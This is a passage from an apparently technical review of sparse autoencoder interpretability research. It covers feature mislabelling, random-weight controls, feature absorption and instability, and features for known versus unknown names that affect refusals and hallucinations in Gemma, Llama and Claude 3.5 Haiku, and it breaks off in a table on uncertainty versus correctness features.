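A feature in layer 29 had almost the same label, "references to coffee", but it was active on the token "coff", including the one in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues steered it strongly downwards while the model completed a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The model wrote "casket" instead of the "coffin" it had written without steering, so the feature affected the spelling but not the meaning. A "Morocco" feature in layer 18 also responded to "morsel" and "morals", so features like this are not limited to layers close to the output, where one might expect them because the model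 is producing its next token.

The hazard feature, also in layer 18, is labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It was active on exposure to loud noise and new ideas, but also on the exposure of a photograph. When the researchers steered it downwards on a prompt about camera settings, the model replaced "exposure" with "the way a picture looks". Steering also changed the model's advice about chemistry experiments from wearing protective glasses to pouring chemicals carefully. A feature that responds to the word "exposure" would explain the photography result better than the label does. The chemistry result may reflect something about hazards, but it is a single example and the new advice is still about safety.

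The labels were no better at distinguishing similar features. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each one, such as "WiFi" for cafés. Only two of the five responded to their own terms more strongly than the other four did. One feature, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". In layer 15, a feature supposedly about climate change was active on 97% of all tokens.

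Ronge and colleagues picked these cases and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. Their study therefore shows that such mislabelling happens, but not how common it is.

### Rivals to the label

A feature's strongest example might be "WARNING: If the valve fails, toxic gas could escape". The label "things that could go wrong" fits, but so do at least four others: warning words, negative tone, conditional sentences and safety-manual style. If the other top examples are similar, an explainer cannot tell which label is right.

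These rival interpretations are plausible because dictionaries contain features for some of them. In Llama 3.1, Ronge and colleagues found one feature for "would have" and similar conditional phrases, and another for regret, mourning and sadness. Both behaved as expected from their labels. The table gives constructed passages that could distinguish each rival interpretation from the concept of hazard.

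| What the feature may track | No hazard, but should activate the rival | Hazard, but should not activate the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Warning vocabulary | The museum has a fine collection of old danger signs. | She let the toddler play beside the open well. |
| Negative sentiment | The film was dull and the seats were filthy. | What a lovely morning to skate on the first thin ice! |
| Conditional phrasing | If it stays dry, we could eat outside. | The lift cable is down to its last strand. |
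| Safety-manual genre | Keep this booklet and store it with your receipt. | Grandad is up on the roof again in his slippers. |

### A crossed test of concept and cue

A crossed test varies the concept and a surface cue separately. Suppose a researcher collects 400 passages, 100 for each combination of hazard and warning words, and counts how many activate the feature. The counts here are invented:

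| | Warning words present | Warning words absent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard described | 92 | 31 |
| No hazard described | 58 | 3 |

Ordinary scoring mostly compares the 92% case with the 3% case, because typical active passages have both the hazard and the words, and random passages have neither. A scorer that predicted activity from the label would be right on 92% of passages with both and 97% of passages with neither, so the label would look excellent, with an average of 94.5%.

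The other two cells change the picture. To find the average effect of the warning words, the researcher compares passages with and without them, first where there is a hazard and then where there is none:

$$\text{effect of cue} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(92-31)+(58-3)\right] = 58$$

The effect of the hazard is the same calculation down the columns:

$$\text{effect of concept} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(92-58)+(31-3)\right] = 31$$

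With 100 passages per cell, each effect has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The difference between the two effects is 27 points, with a margin of about 13, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The feature responds mainly to the words, but the hazard increases the response whether or not the words are present. "Warning language, especially about real dangers" would be a better label.

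The feature would look more sensitive in ordinary text than in the crossed test. Suppose that out of 1,000 ordinary passages, 90 describe a hazard in warning words, 10 describe one without them, 100 contain warning words but no hazard, and 800 have neither. If the feature were active at the same rates as in the crossed test, it would be active on about 86 of the 100 hazards. In that test it was active on only 123 of 200, or about 62%, because half of those hazards were described without warning words. In the ordinary text it would also be active on about 82 passages with no hazard, so its specificity (the share of active passages that describe a hazard) would be about 51%.

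The cell with 31 is hard to interpret because hazards described without warning words are harder to recognise, and the model may have missed some of them. The feature might then be inactive because the model represented no danger, even if the label is correct. The researcher could ask the model whether each passage describes something dangerous and repeat the calculation using only the passages it classifies correctly.

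Crossing all four rivals with the concept would take 2⁵ = 32 cells, or 3,200 passages at 100 per cell. Crossing one rival at a time takes fewer passages but could miss a feature that activates only when two cues appear together. Researchers can also fill the cell that has cue words but no concept by inserting the words into unrelated text, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* does for features that seem to represent reasoning.

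The crossed test can separate two of the four readings, wording and topic, but it can't show whether a feature tracks a state of the model. The tests of the code error feature have the same limit.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) ran a real test of similar design in Serbian, which has two alphabets. Converting a sentence from one alphabet to the other changes every written character but none of the words, so the test can separate the effect of script from that of meaning. The study also used translations and rewordings to separate the effects of language and wording. It found groups of features that followed meaning across languages, but labels could fail systematically in languages and scripts that were probably rare in the training data. The labels did not indicate where they would fail.

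## Whether the features belong to the model or to the tool that finds them

A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of features from any activations it receives, so some of those features may reflect the text or the autoencoder more than anything the model learned. The most direct check is to run the whole procedure on an untrained model.

### A transformer with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

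- the trained model
- the model before its first training step
- the trained model with random numbers in place of every weight, drawn with the same mean and variance as the originals
- the same randomised model, but with the original embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token)
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise for every token, so that a word looked different each time it occurred

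They trained autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, and only the control scored close to chance. Detection scoring gave similar results, so a quirk of fuzzing probably doesn't explain the overlap. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in small models.

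A random network can produce features with good labels because the text already has structure. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where z lists the few things present in the text and D holds their directions. A random weight matrix W turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

Only the directions change, so an autoencoder may still recover the list z. The real networks also have nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much of the result this accounts for.

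One feature from an untrained model was active on "trainers", whether these were tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another, from a randomised model, was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama labelled it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. The examples share only a token, although the label sounds abstract.

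To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

Here $q_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A feature active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different words has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but tended to stay low in random ones. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and a high label score.

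Entropy is a rough measure of abstractness, since a feature active on random words would also have high entropy. But it fits the earlier distinction between concepts and surface cues. A random transformer could easily produce a feature for the word "perhaps", which an explainer might well label "uncertainty". Such a model seems much less likely to produce the code error feature.

A good label score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of features from a trained model and 85% of features from a random one reach a certain score. Reaching that score then raises the odds that a feature came from the trained model by a factor of only 90/85, or about 1.06. Autoencoders may still find more in trained models than in random ones; Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores fail to show it.

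### Random parts in the autoencoder

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomise parts of the tool. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a dictionary of 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder weights at random values. In the mildest version, the feature directions could move during training, but their cosine similarity to their random starting points had to stay at 0.8 or more.

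The mildest version did almost as well as an ordinary dictionary, with an average label score of 0.88 against 0.90. But its directions weren't entirely random, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The stricter versions did worse. With fixed directions, one type of autoencoder explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and with a fixed encoder only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. So learning improves the dictionary, but the last part of the improvement hardly changes the label scores.

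Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time and some far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike concepts in real text, but the result shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the rare concepts.

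### Splitting and absorption

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have a single feature for all hedging. In a larger one, this might split into separate features for legal hedging ("to the extent that the law permits"), scientific hedging ("these results suggest") and polite hedging ("I was wondering whether"), which is called feature splitting. A researcher who saw only the larger dictionary might conclude that the model has no general representation of hedging.

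Splitting does little harm if the researcher finds all the parts. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for them by training a probe on the best single feature for a concept, then adding others one at a time. A clear jump in accuracy suggests the new feature is another part of the same concept. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, the concept "starts with L" was split into one feature for capital L and another for lowercase l.

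Feature absorption, the failure mentioned earlier in which a narrower feature takes the place of a general one, is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents uncertainty with the direction (1, 0), and adds (0, 1) when the uncertainty is about a date. General uncertainty gives the activation (1, 0), and uncertainty about a date gives (1, 1). Two dictionaries can rebuild both activations perfectly:

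| | Separate features | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of "uncertainty" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of "uncertain date" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Strengths under general uncertainty | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths when unsure of a date | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Penalty when unsure of a date | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The second dictionary needs only one active feature for dates, because that feature's direction already includes uncertainty. The encoder's weights for the general feature are (1, −1), so it stays inactive on those tokens (1 − 1 = 0). The penalty is the strength times the length of the direction, or √2 ≈ 1.41. If 20 of every 100 uncertain tokens concern dates, the total penalty falls from 120λ to about 108λ, so training favours absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove the general result for a loss that penalises strengths alone, where the reduction is larger.

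In this example, the feature labelled "uncertainty" has perfect specificity and 80% sensitivity. Someone who used it to catch unreliable answers would miss every doubtful date, including the bridge question used earlier to separate the four readings. Suppressing the feature on that question would also change nothing, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model does not use its uncertainty.

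Chanin and colleagues found a real case in Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", for which the dictionary had a separate feature, 1085. Suppressing feature 1085 made the model much worse at identifying the first letter of "short". Suppressing it had no significant effect once they removed the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S", so the narrower feature had been carrying the spelling information.

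They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their tests on language models all used first letters, because the correct answer is easy to check. How much absorption affects features for doubt is unknown, but training encourages it wherever a general concept has common special cases.

### No dictionary size is the right one

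A larger dictionary might recover missing concepts, and a smaller one might reduce splitting. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any size gives the model's basic units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test whether smaller dictionaries were complete, researchers added features to them from larger GPT-2 dictionaries. An added feature makes the rebuilt activations more accurate if it carries new information and less accurate if it duplicates existing features. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657, including one for "make sure", had no close match in a dictionary half the size. Features with no close match tended to improve the smaller dictionary, so it had been missing information.

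Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because the sparsity penalty favours features for combinations once there is room for them. Three colours and three shapes need six features, and a blue square activates two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E.

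These parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Still, when given the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the feature's own label out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The study covers two fairly small models, and Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

Some of the activation also falls outside the dictionary at every size. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the share of variance left unexplained by a dictionary of W features:

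$$\text{unexplained share} = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

The formula gives about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation for dictionaries with about 60 active features per token. Part of the error is a simple linear function of the activation, but about 12% of the variance remained unexplained even after Engels and colleagues allowed for this. Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. A signal of uncertainty could be in the unexplained variance.

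### Training again with a different seed

Even with the same model, data and size, two dictionaries can differ because training starts from random numbers, set by a seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds. For each feature $d_i$ in one dictionary, they calculated how often a similar direction appeared in the other 95:

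$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

The average was about 0.75. Many features reappeared in almost every dictionary, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between. Removing a set of stable features hurt the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Abstract features seem more likely to be stable. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4% of the labels for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. Labels can mislead, as the "Stark" example shows, but a count of the tokens that activated each feature gave a similar result.

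As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, so they were not just noise. Each training run divided that region differently. If an uncertainty feature appears in one run but not in the next, the second dictionary may therefore still represent the same information along different axes.

Stability also depends on the settings of the autoencoder. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder kept 64 features active, 56% when it kept 128, and almost none when it kept 256. Six statistics from a single run were enough to rank a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time, so a researcher with only one dictionary can make a reasonable guess about which features would survive retraining.

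Two features with matching directions can still behave differently. In the absorption example, the "uncertainty" direction is (1, 0) in both dictionaries, but only one of the features is active on dates. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter test that also compares the encoders, again with a threshold of 0.7. The two encoders in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.707, so they would barely pass.

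### Does steering settle it?

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can answer, largely correctly, that steering and suppression test the model itself. In one experiment, steering the code error feature made Claude correct a misspelled variable. Nobody could repeat this with a random transformer, which produces gibberish, so the direction must have affected something Claude had learned.

A direction can affect the model's output without being a unit that the model uses. If a feature has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction the model does use, steering the feature by 10 adds 6 along that direction, which may be enough to change the output. Korznikov and colleagues ran a demanding test of such edits, in which changing features should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The ordinary dictionary scored 0.72, and the mildest of their restricted versions scored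 0.73. Fully random directions still scored around 0.6. The test selects a whole set of features to change, so it provides little evidence about whether any one of them is a natural unit.

Another reply is that similar features recur across models. Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic feature extraction and steering in Llama, and Brinkmann and colleagues found shared grammatical features in both Llama and Aya. These results fit what Ronge and colleagues call weak universality, the idea that models with similar tasks, data and architectures develop similar features. Recurrence makes it unlikely that a feature is an accident of one training run. But the feature could still come from the text, because two transformers with random weights could both yield a feature for "Stark". Recurrence is stronger evidence when the feature is absent from a random-weights control.

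The strongest reply is that a useful description need not be unique. A ship's position can be given in latitude and longitude or as a distance and bearing from a lighthouse, and both are correct. Leask and colleagues accept that dictionaries may be useful without being canonical, and recommend trying several sizes for each task. Features used to catch unreliable answers should be judged by how well they predict errors on new questions, alone or in groups. The obvious alternative is a probe trained directly on the activations, and in the first-letter tests the probes did better on average than the features from any dictionary.

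### What an author may claim from one dictionary

An author using one dictionary can report that a particular feature, in a named model and layer, was active on a stated share of the answers the model was uncertain about, and that suppressing it reduced hedging by a stated amount. These measurements hold even if another dictionary divides the space differently. Calling the feature *the* uncertainty feature of the model also implies that the model has a single such unit and that this dictionary has isolated it.

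It is even riskier to claim that a model lacks a feature or has a certain number of them. If no feature responds to doubt about dates, researchers should train a probe for that doubt before concluding that the model doesn't represent it. Finding eleven features for doubt in a dictionary doesn't establish that the model distinguishes eleven kinds, since a larger dictionary might have thirty.

Researchers can reduce some of these doubts with little computing time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about twelve hours on one graphics processor for each dictionary, so testing a second seed, a second size and a random-weights control on a small open model would take days. Only the developer can run these checks on a commercial model such as Claude.

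## Features for names the model knows and does not know

Most of the experiments so far varied the text a model reads but not what the model knows. Names make it easy to vary what it knows while keeping the wording of the question the same. A model may have learned one basketball player's birthplace and nothing about another player. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used this contrast to look for features in Gemma 2 that separate known names from unknown ones. The paper suggests that these features are a form of self-knowledge. A simpler explanation is that they track how familiar a name is.

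### Sorting names by the model's own answers

Ferrando and colleagues took between 7,487 and 10,895 names each of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each name, they had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". The sentences covered several attributes, for example a player's birthplace, birth date and teams.

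A name counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded the names in between. So "known" describes the model's performance, not how famous the name is. The rule misclassifies some names, because a model can guess a film's genre without knowing the film, or know a city only through facts that Wikidata doesn't list.

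They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. The score of a feature for unknown names is

$$s = P(\text{active} \mid \text{unknown name}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{known name})$$

and the score for known names is the same difference reversed. Suppose a feature is active on 80% of unknown players and 10% of known ones, which gives 0.70. If it scores 0.60 on films, 0.65 on cities and 0.30 on songs, its overall score is the lowest of the four, 0.30. The researchers chose the features with the highest overall scores from all layers, after excluding any that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

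Contrastive selection can pick features that respond to surface cues. Taking the lowest of the four scores reduces this risk, because a feature for rare surnames would score poorly on song titles. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

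Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B and 55% in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 6% and 22% for the known-name feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13%. The unknown-name feature was active more often in all three models, as expected, but in both Gemma models it was inactive on nearly half of the titles. Some titles may have appeared in the training data anyway.

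### Refusals and invented answers

The researchers found these features in the base version of Gemma 2, which was trained only to predict text. They tested steering on the chat version, which Google had also trained to decline some questions it cannot answer.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined some of them without steering, and almost 100% for all four types of name when the unknown-name feature was strengthened. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. The version of the paper presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025 gives an example of each effect. The model normally gives LeBron James's birthplace as Akron, Ohio, but with the unknown-name feature strengthened it replied that it couldn't provide personal details. It normally declined to say when Wilson Brown, a made-up player, was born,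 but with the known-name feature strengthened it described him as a baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

To find out whether the model relies on the unknown-name feature, the researchers removed its direction d from every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W - W d\, d^{\top}$$

Here d has length 1 and the output of each matrix is a row vector. If d is (0, 1), a matrix that would have written (3, 2) now writes (3, 0). Removing the direction this way is more thorough than suppressing a feature at one layer, because no later layer can write the direction back. Refusals fell sharply, so the chat model had been using the direction to refuse.

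The dictionaries came from the base model, which had not yet been through the chat training that rewards declining to answer. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that chat training connected an existing recognition signal to a new response. This would also explain why a feature found in data without refusals controls refusals so well.

The near-100% figure needs some caution, because Ferrando and colleagues used steering vectors about twice as long as the residual stream vector and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, shows how such a count can mislead. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, steering along a refusal direction made every answer begin like a refusal, but only about a third continued as one. Making the model write the opening words without steering had the same result. In Gemma 2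 2B, however, 87% of the answers that began like refusals became full refusals when the steering vector was longer than the activation. Ferrando and colleagues steered that strongly, so most of the refusals they counted were probably real.

### Attention to the name

The effect on refusals could come from a direct link between the feature and the words of an apology. A second experiment tested whether the feature also affects how the model retrieves facts.

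Transformers move information between tokens with components called attention heads. In Gemma 2 2B, some heads in the later layers attend to a name and copy its attributes to the end of the prompt, where the model uses them to answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these heads extracts "Clippers" and "Raptors", the names of two of his teams. The heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

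When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature on a known name, attention to the name fell. Strengthening the known-name feature on an unknown name raised it. They compared each effect with those of ten random features at the same strength, using 100 prompts:

| Model | Known-name feature raised attention significantly more than | Unknown-name feature lowered attention significantly more than |
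|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 random features | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Only the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 9B clearly failed, though the second-best feature for unknown names in that model beat nine of the ten. For the Gemma models, steering was at most a quarter as strong as in the refusal experiment.

The effect on attention is better evidence for the monitoring reading than the refusals are, because there is no obvious reason why a feature that only promoted hedging phrases such as "I don't have access" would change how later heads look up facts. But the features had much less effect on what the model said about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", or the same question about other unknown names, Gemma leaned towards "yes", and steering shifted the balance only slightly.

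### The default refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features of this kind interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder instead of a sparse autoencoder. The transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's neurons from 30 million features, which let them estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the others on a given prompt. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among those successes.

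One example uses the name Michael Batkin, which the model doesn't recognise. The model completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". But when a user asked which sport he plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him.

On the chat question, sport-related features pushed the model to name a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushed it towards the apology. The "can't answer" features get input from features active on chat prompts in general, so they seem to be on by default. They also get input from "unknown name" features. The words of the name and a general feature for first names activate these "unknown name" features. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic calls it counter-intuitive that Claude declines by default.

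When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

A toy version with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Let k be the strength of the "known answer" features, u that of the "unknown name" features and c that of the "can't answer" features:

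$$u = \max(0,\ 2 - k), \qquad c = \max(0,\ 3 + u - k)$$

The 3 is the default input from the chat format, and the model declines if c is above 2.

| Question | k | u | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | 0 | 2 | 5 | declines |
| Jordan's sport | 6 | 0 | 0 | answers correctly |
| A familiar researcher's paper, which the model can't recall | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | invents an answer |
| The same question with k reduced | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | declines |

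Most of the interventions were consistent with this explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited the same features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical".

But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline, which Lindsey and colleagues had not expected. Strong inhibition from the "known answer" features might explain the result, since raising u to 2 for Jordan in the toy version also leaves c at 0. Lindsey and colleagues also needed intervention strengths well above the features' normal values to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

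### A familiar name with missing facts

The last two rows of the table correspond to a hallucination that Lindsey and colleagues studied. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the Haiku study, the model declined to answer.

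The "known answer" features found in the Jordan example were inactive for Batson. For Karpathy, several were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them raised the activity of the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features substantially and eventually made the model decline to answer. So the model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off the default refusal, and then guessed a plausible paper.

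If this is right, the "known answer" features don't reliably track whether the model knows the answer. But the trace covers only one prompt, and another hallucination might have a different cause.

### Models that guess by default

Not all chat models decline by default. Kazei tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. It answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. All 147 refusals were for questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly every such question mentions a year. Another 153 questions were about obscure older facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards. The model answered about two thirds of these wrongly and never declined.

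Qwen's refusals seem to depend more on recent dates than on missing knowledge. Kazei found features for the language of refusal but no concentrated feature for making things up, and suggests that the model guesses by default when a fact is missing. This is roughly the reverse of the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two results need not conflict, since different companies trained the models to behave differently.

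A model can also recognise whether it knows a name but still answer when it doesn't. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names. In every model, probes could distinguish famous names from invented ones almost perfectly before the answer began. But in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them invented, the models declined twice and hedged once.

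These results support the state reading for the Polish models but not the monitoring reading. The models contained information about whether a name was familiar, but it had little effect on whether they answered.

Ferrando and colleagues' own replication in Llama 3.1 8B also succeeded only in part. Strengthening the unknown-name feature increased refusals and removing its direction reduced them, but strengthening the known-name feature did not reduce them.

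### Knowledge or familiarity?

The familiarity objection is that these features detect how well the model recognises a name, whether or not it can answer the question. Recognition and the ability to answer usually go together, because a model that has seen a name has often also seen facts about it.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the simplest version of the objection, that the features might only track predictability. The last token of a famous name is often easy to predict from the tokens before it. Across a large set of web text, the correlation between each feature's activity and the probability of the token was at most 0.07 in all three models. This rules out the simplest version but not the broader objection, because a name can be very familiar without being predictable, such as "Paris" after "I once flew to".

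Where the features appear limits what they can represent. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the relation comes after the title, and activations in these models cannot depend on later tokens. A feature read at the last token of the title can therefore track at most whether the model knows anything about the film, not whether it knows the director. The features in Haiku could in principle track whether the model knows the requested fact, because Lindsey and colleagues read them after the whole question. In the Karpathy example, however, they fail to distinguish knowing that fact from knowing something about the person.

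Sorting names by the model's answers doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either, because correct answers are much more common for popular names. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured this in Llama 3 8B, using monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often a name occurs in the training data. The model answered correctly for 5% of the least popular subjects and 52% of the most popular ones. A feature for popularity would therefore have a good separation score.

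Cheang and colleagues also divided the wrong answers into two kinds. An associated error relies on something the model has learned about the subject, as when it gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a city that often appears with his name in the training data. Other errors are guesses with little connection to the subject. To distinguish the two, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

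Existing detectors ranked guesses as more suspect than correct answers 86–93% of the time, where 50% is chance. For associated errors, which resemble real recall, the figure in Llama was 48–69%. Models trained to decline did so for 82% of guesses but only 33% of associated errors. For the most popular subjects, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were guesses, so associated errors made up about 29% of the mistakes. For the least popular subjects, they made up about 1% of the mistakes.

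Brzezinka's results support the same conclusion. The smallest Polish model separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but it gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous ones and got only 6 right under a more lenient standard. Recognition of a name thus develops well before reliable knowledge of the person.

For obscure subjects, some of the information about whether an answer is true may not exist until the model writes the answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) finds that signals of truth in such cases come mostly from patterns in the generated answer, which a feature on the name would miss.

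A direct test of whether a feature tracks familiarity or knowledge would need names that the model has seen often but can't answer questions about, or the reverse. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) defines an unknown name by searching the training data for it instead of checking the model's answers. Researchers could combine the two methods to find names that occur often in the training data but about which the model gets every fact wrong. A feature for familiarity should respond to these names as it does to known names, while a feature for knowledge should respond as it does to unknown ones. Researchers could easily create the opposite case by giving a few facts about an invented person in the prompt and then asking about one of them.

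Even if the familiarity objection is correct, the features may still count as metacognitive, because people also use familiarity to judge what they know. Psychologists use the term "feeling of knowing" for the sense that an answer is in memory before one has retrieved it. In 1992, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise unfamiliar arithmetic problems and decide very quickly each time whether to recall the answer or calculate it. They tended to choose recall when they had often seen the pair of numbers, even if the operation was new and they could not have learned the answer. Karpathy's name seems to have had a similar effect on Claude.

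Familiarity is also relative to the model. A hit song released after training is famous in the world but unfamiliar to the model, so a feature that is active on its title tracks something about the model's own memory. In Gemma, the feature affects both attention and refusals, which meets the requirement that other processing use the signal. The feature monitors whether the model recognizes the name, and the model treats recognition as a sign that it can answer. People who are too quick to rely on recall can still notice that nothing comes to mind and start calculating. In the Karpathy example, Claude either had no such second check or did not use it, and named a paper anyway.

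## Features for uncertainty and features for being wrong

A model can be wrong without showing any doubt, as Claude seems to have been about the Karpathy paper. It can also be unsure which of several answers is right and still pick the correct one. So a feature that tracks uncertainty doesn't necessarily track mistakes. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked separately for features linked to uncertainty and features linked to mistakes in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using published dictionaries for every layer. They conclude that the models represent uncertainty and correctness differently. Their evidence for features that affect uncertainty is good, but the features they link only to mistakes may be mostly noise.

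### Four groups of answers

The questions came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions with four options each. Patel and colleagues took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer and measured its uncertainty by the output entropy over the four options:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log p_i$$

Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 0.97 and options B, C and D 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.17, using natural logarithms (the bridge example used base 2). If the probabilities are instead 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four equally likely options. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer. If the correct answer is D, the model is wrong in both cases, but only in the second is the entropy high enough to signal uncertainty.

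Patel and colleagues used half of the set, about 7,000 questions, to find features and kept the other half for testing. They called the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest uncertain, and left out the middle half. This gave four groups:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A | B |
| Uncertain | C | D |

They then made two comparisons for each feature. Groups C and A are both right, so a difference between them should reflect confidence. Groups B and A are both confident, so a difference should reflect correctness. A feature passed a comparison if it was more active in the uncertain or wrong group and a rank test gave a p-value below 0.05. The results sort the features into three classes:

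| Class | More active in | Llama | Gemma |
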